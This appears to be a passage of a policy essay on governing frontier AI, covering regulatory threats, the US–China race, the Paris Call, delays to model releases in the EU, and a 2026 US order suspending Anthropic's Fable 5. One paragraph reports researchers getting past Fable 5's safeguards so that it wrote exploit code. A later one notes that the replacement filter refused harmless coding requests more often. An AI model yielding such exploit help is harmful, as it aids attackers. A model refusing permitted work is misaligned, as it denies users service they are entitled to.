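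Companies sometimes carry out their threats. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 over a law that made it pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 after Spain changed the law. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 rather than pay for it, while Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. The model fits these cases quite well, because news earned the companies little directly and they could drop it while keeping their other business in the country. A developer would give up far more by withdrawing its main model from the EU.

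Cost estimates also give some reason to doubt the threats. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected the AI Act to add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. These figures predate the frontier rules, but even a 17% increase would rarely justify abandoning a market as large as the EU, unless the product was barely profitable there.

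A legislator who hears that a rule will drive companies away should ask what has happened elsewhere. Good evidence would be a company that withdrew soon after a rule took effect, stayed in similar countries without the rule, and returned once the government changed it. Google News in Spain comes close to this standard. A company's warning while lobbying against a bill does not meet this standard, although it may turn out to be correct. The legislator could also ask the company for its profit in the jurisdiction and its estimated compliance cost, and treat a refusal to give either figure as a reason for doubt.

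### "If we slow down, China wins"

A country that restrains its own AI developers may fall behind. Landemore and Tang call "If we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding regulation. They describe a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. Each company says it cannot slow down because of its competitors, and the companies together say the same about China. If the two countries could agree, the companies would lose their best excuse for not slowing down.

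The argument is partly about how long a lead lasts. CEPS puts the gap between proprietary models and models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, at about six months. Suppose American developers are 180 days ahead of their Chinese rivals and must wait 75 days, about the middle of the range Amodei proposed, before using each new model to build the next. If the Chinese developers never waited, the Americans would still be 30 days ahead after two waits but 45 days behind after a third. The lead would therefore survive one pause, but a permanent rule would eventually need Chinese cooperation or some other way to preserve it. The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because developers who are behind learn from the leader's models and would have less to copy if the leader slowed down.

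### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang see the race as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter settles for the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

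Let S be the value to each side of pacing together and H the value of racing. Pacing while the other side races is worth nothing. The table shows one side's payoff in each game, with S = 10 and H = 6.

| Your choice | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, in either game | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 6 | 6 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 6 |

In the stag hunt, if you think your rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 6. Pacing is the better choice if p is above 0.6, or in general if p > H/S, where H is the payoff from racing and S is the payoff when both sides pace. For two countries to both pace, each has to be more than 60% sure that the other will.

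The trust required rises quickly with more parties. If there are five and cooperation fails when any one of them races, each needs the other four to pace. If a party judges the other four independently and gives each the same probability q of pacing, it should pace only if q⁴ > 0.6, which means about 88% trust in each. With ten parties the figure is about 94%. Inspectors who watch everyone would help, because their reports could raise each party's confidence in all the others at once.

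The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be the only one who slows down. According to the "China wins" argument, that outcome is a disaster, so its value should be below zero. If it is worth −4, pacing is worth 10p − 4(1 − p), and the required trust rises from 60% to about 71%. But someone who thinks racing is likely to end in catastrophe will value racing at less than 6. If racing is worth only 3, and pacing alone is again worth 0, 30% trust is enough. Evidence about the dangers of frontier AI can therefore make cooperation easier even if it doesn't increase trust between rivals.

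In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because even a country certain that its rival would pace would get 12 by racing and only 10 by pacing. Inspections alone would not solve this, because inspectors could only confirm that someone had cheated. The parties would also need a penalty larger than the gain of 2 from cheating, such as losing access to chips.

Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what their leaders believe. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, which is plausible if the leading country would also suffer from an AI catastrophe. But a president who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world permanently does face a prisoner's dilemma. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes Norway's prime minister,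 Jonas Gahr Støre, summarising Trump's position as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." If Støre is right, US leaders need to be persuaded that the lead is worth less than they think, as well as reassured that China would slow down too.

### The Paris Call

Governments began several joint efforts in the second half of 2026. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a later list, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to make nine governments and drops Japan's Sakana AI to leave nine companies.

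The developers promised to build ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the most valuable commitment in the text, because most laws barely cover training and internal use. Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing news of incidents would help.

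Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The stag hunt suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic need to know whether Google and the Chinese developers will slow down, which they cannot learn from a declaration those rivals have not signed. The version on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page names verification as an urgent priority, while the Canadian version omits the word. Neither version provides for anyone to carry out verification.

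### The UN and the EU's global pact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a multilateral framework by next year with "independent, credible oversight" (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The UN could give a voice to countries that have no frontier developer but share the danger. But the General Assembly, which can pass a resolution by majority vote, cannot bind its members, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. In September, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

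The EU hopes that American politics will now make a global pact easier. According to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk, the EU renewed its efforts after the midterms, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to work with the new Congress but expects it to take time.

Even in a friendlier Congress, Democrats could not conclude a pact without Trump and many Republicans, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. Congress could instead pass a law imposing a waiting period on American developers only once China accepts a comparable one and lets inspectors check it. The law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, but it would avoid the worst outcome in the stag hunt because American developers would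 never have to wait alone.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed an international "technology stability" body to set norms and limits for AI. The idea grew out of a G7 meeting in June 2026, where national leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Altman suggested a forum in which countries could agree on standards. Hemmadi (2026) reports that Carney compared this forum to the Financial Stability Board.

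Carney, a former central banker, once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members include the United States and China. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it works because national regulators sit on it, agree on standards and enforce them at home against banks they already supervise. An AI board would start with much weaker members, since the American government has no general power to stop a dangerous model. It could still compare test results, define which incidents countries must report to one another, and publish a yearly list of the companies that fall short.

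Progress has been slow, although supporters call the effort urgent. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading it, AI minister Evan Solomon pointed to domestic laws and Canada's funding for Yoshua Bengio's research, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Carney raised AI with President Xi Jinping on 17 November, but the Canadian account mentions only stronger cooperation, with no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). The next day Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon was still saying that countries needed to set something up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability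 board is urgent* (2026).

The talks with Xi are still worth having, because a board without China could not reassure Washington. Canada has no leading frontier developer to protect, which may make it a more acceptable host than the United States or China. But it depends heavily on American trade, so Washington could pressure it as it did over the digital tax.

### What smaller countries can do without the superpowers

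A pact on the pace of frontier AI needs the United States and China, because their developers would have to slow down, but other countries can set rules for selling models without either government. In *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, BetaKit reports on a meeting in Ottawa where policy specialists argued that middle powers should shape such rules together. One participant dismissed the idea that Carney could achieve much by calling for a pause on his own.

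If Canada acted alone, a developer might leave its small market rather than comply, but Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU together would be a very large market to give up. They could require outside testing and prompt incident reports as a condition of sale, and a developer would probably apply the same tests to its models everywhere. They would have less success with a rule on AI research, because a company can do research in private without selling anything.

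The first country to act would still risk acting alone. The 2015 Paris climate agreement addressed a similar concern by taking effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. Governments could pass the same AI rule now and have it take effect once the participating markets account for, say, 30% of frontier developers' worldwide revenue. Until then, no member would lose access to a model because of the rule, and each new member would bring the rule closer to taking effect.

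## What setting its own rules may cost a jurisdiction in access to frontier models

A country that regulates frontier models strictly may get them late or not at all. Developers often warn of this, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tried to measure how often it happens.

### How often Europe has had to wait

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by GovAI in June 2026, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Using US release dates as the baseline, the researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Those shares are about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 cases in the dataset seem to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets.

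The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text models.

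Britain kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a government can shorten delays by telling companies early what a rule requires, without weakening the rule.

The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the study ended, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study is therefore good evidence about privacy law but provides very little evidence about safety law.

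The EU waited only once for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That model was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached Europeans 71 days after Americans. Developers could build on it from the first day, so the delay mostly affected ordinary users. The UK never waited for a top-ranked model. Delays have also become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found none for any publicly released model.

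The rates vary widely between companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, well over twice the overall rate. The count also weights minor and major models equally. And a company that is late for several reasons may prefer to blame a regulator in public, which would inflate the 56.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, who wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. That is sensible advice, but they would also need to know what the data protection rules achieved, and they cannot learn that from a count of delays.

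### The wait for Mythos

European governments can also lose access for reasons that have little to do with their own rules. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix their systems first.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the Mythos preview almost immediately. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talks with Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that by mid-April Anthropic was planning to give British banks the model within a week. The European Commission met with the company four or five times but still had no access by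 11 May, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

OpenAI offered the Commission its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's dealings with governments, said AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". But OpenAI had decided by itself what to share and when, and the offer brought it good publicity while making a rival look worse.

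Schaefer gives two explanations for the EU's wait. The first is that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. The second comes from Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, who suggested that Anthropic wanted excellent testers with little risk of leaks or bureaucracy, and that the British institute had a track record while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Fear of European bureaucracy may have played a part, but OpenAI's offer shows that EU law did not prevent a developer from sharing such a model.

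In early June Anthropic agreed in principle to give the next version, Mythos 5, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received it in September, three months after selected partners did. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. In August the Commission had gained the power to demand access, but it has not said whether pressure led to the agreement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Nor has anyone said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a version with more safeguards would give different test results.

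Britain's better treatment did not last. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the British institute out of testing before releasing Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Like its American counterpart, the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access.

It is hard to say how much the EU lost by waiting. European banks run a lot of ageing software, and attackers might have found its flaws first. But LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already successfully repairing flaws with less sophisticated models.

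### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

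Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find which of their systems called it and redirect them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

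The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company was defending its own product, but if its claim is right, removing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from that technique.

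The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a certain export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. The department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

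Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the department had this power. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its code or its weights, the numbers that training sets. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. It could respond that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the regulations do not treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

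A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but on 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. It made no such promises to foreign governments, though their citizens had lost the same service. Some of Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 came back, which may explain part of ENISA's delay.

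Nobody outside the United States and few people inside it had a say in this. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Anthropic was not the only company affected. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that British politicians drew different lessons from the shutdown. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building its own AI. More British AI capacity might have reduced the disruption, but looser British rules would not have kept Fable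 5 running. GovAI's researchers concluded that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### When a rule is worth its delay

A legislator can estimate the expected loss from a delay by multiplying the chance that the rule causes one by its length in days and the value of a day's access. That value is how much better the new model is than the best one people can already use. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June lost its advantage over Opus 4.8 and had the trouble of switching.

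Suppose a country wants developers to test every frontier model before selling it there. Four important models come out each year. The rule adds 10 percentage points to the chance that each arrives late, a delay lasts 70 days, and each day of delay costs the country $5 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × 70 × $5 million, or $35 million for each model and $140 million a year.

Suppose the rule also cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $200 million a year, so the country gains $60 million overall. If the rule delayed more than about 14% of models, it would cost more than it saved.

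The 10% figure is realistic for past European rules, because GovAI's researchers blamed regulation for about 82% of delays and non-releases, and 82% of the EU's 11% is about 9%. The 70 days match the wait for Claude 3 Opus, but that wait may not be typical. The dollar figures are made up.

A foreign government might also cut off access. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a 60-day cut-off. Losing a model that businesses already depend on is worse than waiting for a new one, so assume the cut-off costs $15 million a day. The expected loss is then $180 million a year, more than the rule's delays cost. But if the foreign government would act for its own reasons, as Washington did in June, repealing the rule would not reduce this loss.

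The decision changes if the rule itself makes a cut-off more likely, perhaps because the foreign government retaliates. If the chance rises from 20% to 30%, the rule adds $90 million a year in expected losses and is no longer worthwhile. A backup model that reduced the daily loss from $15 million to $5 million would lower that figure to $30 million, and the rule would be worthwhile again.

| Situation | Harm avoided by the rule | Cost of delays | Added cost of cut-offs | Net yearly effect of the rule |
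|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule does not affect the risk of a cut-off | $200m | $140m | $0 | +$60m |
| Rule delays twice as many models | $200m | $280m | $0 | −$80m |
| A good substitute makes a day's delay cost $2m | $200m | $56m | $0 | +$144m |
| Rule raises the risk of a cut-off to 30% | $200m | $140m | $90m | −$30m |
| Same, but the country has a backup | $200m | $140m | $30m | +$30m |

The backup would be worth buying even without the rule. At a 20% risk of a cut-off, it saves $120 million a year, so the country should be willing to pay up to that much for it. The backup would also let the country survive a cut-off, which makes threats less effective and gives the country more freedom to choose its own rules.

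The harm avoided is the least certain number in the calculation. If the rule cut the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.5%, it would leave the country $40 million a year worse off, and nobody can estimate such risks to within half a percentage point. A rule about sales also would not stop a hacker abroad from using the unrestricted model to attack the country's hospitals, so the legislator should count only the accidents that the rule could prevent.

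A delay is sometimes useful, though, because a country that gets a model 70 days late can first see what goes wrong elsewhere. This matters more for a model that runs bank transfers than for one that edits holiday photographs, and regulators could set their deadlines accordingly.

### What a country can do about its dependence

Governments have five main ways to reduce the damage when a model reaches their country late or not at all. These options differ in price and in what they would let a country control.

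| Response | Main cost | What the country would control | If Washington repeated its June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Computers to run them, and security checks | How it uses and modifies the copies it has | The copies keep working |
| Supply contracts | Cheap energy, building permits or industrial data | Very little beyond compensation | The company has to obey the order |
| Market access | Models withheld, or trade retaliation | Testing and terms of sale | Helps only if Washington cares about the threat |
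| Pooled computing | A share of the bill, and slow joint decisions | A share in each decision | Models built on it keep working |
| Domestic models | Many billions, with no guarantee of catching up | Training, internal use and release | The models keep working |

The cheapest backup is an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can run because its developer publishes the weights. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own machines. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

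A country that relies on open-weight models has no influence over the next model. A Chinese developer could stop publishing its weights, or the Chinese government could tell it to. Users also have to check a foreign model for hidden behaviour, which is difficult. The country's own regulators cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A government that wants both backups and the power to stop a model should keep approved, well-tested copies for essential services rather than encourage everyone to download any new model.

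Supply contracts look attractive because they need no new technology. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) describes proposals for Europe to offer American cloud companies energy and easier permits in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. In another version, Europe would offer access to its factories and their data, with a promise that the data stays local.

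Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects both bargains. She argues that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A factory that has built its processes around one American model no longer has any, so the supplier can change the terms later. She points out that Europe already made this mistake with search engines and app stores, where businesses expected fair access and then had to compete with the platform's own products.

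Courts routinely enforce long-term contracts, so she goes too far in saying they are almost never enforceable. But a contract would not have prevented the June suspension, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department whatever it had promised its customers. A contract could still require the supplier to give a few months' notice before retiring a model for commercial reasons, or to pay for the switch to another, but neither promise is worth decades of cheap electricity.

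A jurisdiction with a large market can instead bargain with the right to sell there. The EU could require developers to give its testers access to a model on the same day as British or American testers, and its AI Act already provides most of the powers to do so. This would put pressure on a company that sells other products in Europe, even if the model in question is not for sale, but much less on an American official concerned about security.

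Allies do have something that Washington needs. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply crucial inputs to the chip industry, including the machines that print advanced chips. Withholding them would badly hurt the allies' own companies, so the threat is suited only to extreme cases. The Fund would prefer that a transatlantic working group settle such disputes before anyone cuts off access to a model. The group would cost almost nothing, and even a rule giving allies 14 days' notice would have helped in June. However, the United States would have to agree to any such arrangement and could ignore it when acting in a hurry.

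### Building models at home

After the suspension, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Nolan cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so the EU and a few partners could pool only part of the remaining 10%. That might be enough to train a good model for cyber defence or public services, but probably not to match the largest American training runs.

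Members of a pool would also have to agree on which models to train and who gets to use them. A country that contributed a tenth of the computers could be outvoted on both, though it would still have more say than it has over Anthropic or OpenAI.

A domestic frontier developer would give a country the most control, because its laws could then apply to training and internal deployment, as California's can. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that France and Europe must build this capability and should reserve some publicly funded computing power for it. It warns that data centres in France would not prevent a cut-off if they run American services. It also argues that there is a chance to recruit the foreign researchers whom the June order barred from using their own employer's models.

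The obstacle to building a domestic model is money. Mistral, the French company closest to the frontier in Europe, was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion in June, and its models lag behind the American ones. A government could fund a model for years and still end up with one that its own hospitals would rather not use.

A national developer does not automatically give the public control, either. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that AI sovereignty is "a question of democracy", because no one country should be able to dominate the others. That is a good reason to spread the technology among countries, but people in France have no more say over Mistral's training runs than Americans have over OpenAI's, unless French or European law gives it to them. A government that has funded a national developer may be reluctant to pass such a law. In 2023 France pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose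 models in the AI Act, partly to protect Mistral. Each new developer would also make it harder for developers to slow down together.

### The EU's sovereignty package

The European Commission had published its own answer, a tech sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the suspension. The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for AI in the energy sector. Blancato (2026) estimates in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* that Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States.

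The Commission hopes for about €422 billion of investment over a decade. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks this down into €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services and AI, and €2 billion for open source. Most of these figures are targets for investment the Commission wants to attract, and it has yet to confirm how Europe will pay.

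The split is odd if the aim is to survive a cut-off. Almost half the money would go to data centres, which do not help if American companies rent them to run American models. Open source, which includes the cheapest kind of backup, would get less than 0.5%. Europe needs more computing power to run any model of its own, but the Commission should say how much of the new capacity will be available to European developers and public services.

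The Cloud and AI Development Act would also set sovereignty standards for public cloud contracts. Only about 10% of these would require a strong European standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest. Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* predicts the opposite complaint, that the rules will keep European armed forces from using the most advanced AI and so make them less secure.

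The 10% could be about right if it covers the services that a sudden cut-off would harm most, such as power grids, emergency services and hospitals. Less urgent services, such as a town library's chatbot, can wait 19 days. The armed forces are the hardest case, because they need both the best model and one that nobody can take away. They could use an American model in normal times and practise switching to a European one, much as a hospital tests its generators.

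### Whether the race is worth joining

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the American companies. She told Fortune that closing the gap may not be worth the cost if their models are only a few percentage points better. She would rather see smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. She also thinks the fear of being left behind "plays into the hands" of the people developing the technology.

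She is probably right about most ordinary work. Even the French AI and Digital Council, which wants Europe to build frontier models, concedes in a footnote that the most advanced ones do not yet necessarily bring significant productivity gains. A translator or an accountant who uses last year's model loses little, so the value of a day's access in the sum above would be low.

Her argument is weaker for computer security, where a small advantage can decide whether the attacker or the defender finds a flaw first. The argument also depends on the gap staying small. If AI systems greatly speed up the research that produces their successors, a country six months behind could be much further behind a year later, and a modest model would be a poor substitute. Europe could prepare for this without entering the race, by paying for computing power that it can use for ordinary services now and for larger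 training runs if the gap widens.

How much to spend on that insurance depends on how much risk people will accept and what else they would give up for it. So far, experts and officials have made most of these decisions. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of independent experts wrote between May and September, leaves the distribution of AI's gains and the health of democracy outside its scope, though it says both need urgent deliberation. A taxpayer in Portugal or Poland who is asked to help pay for a €200 billion programme of data centres might have the most to say about those two questions.
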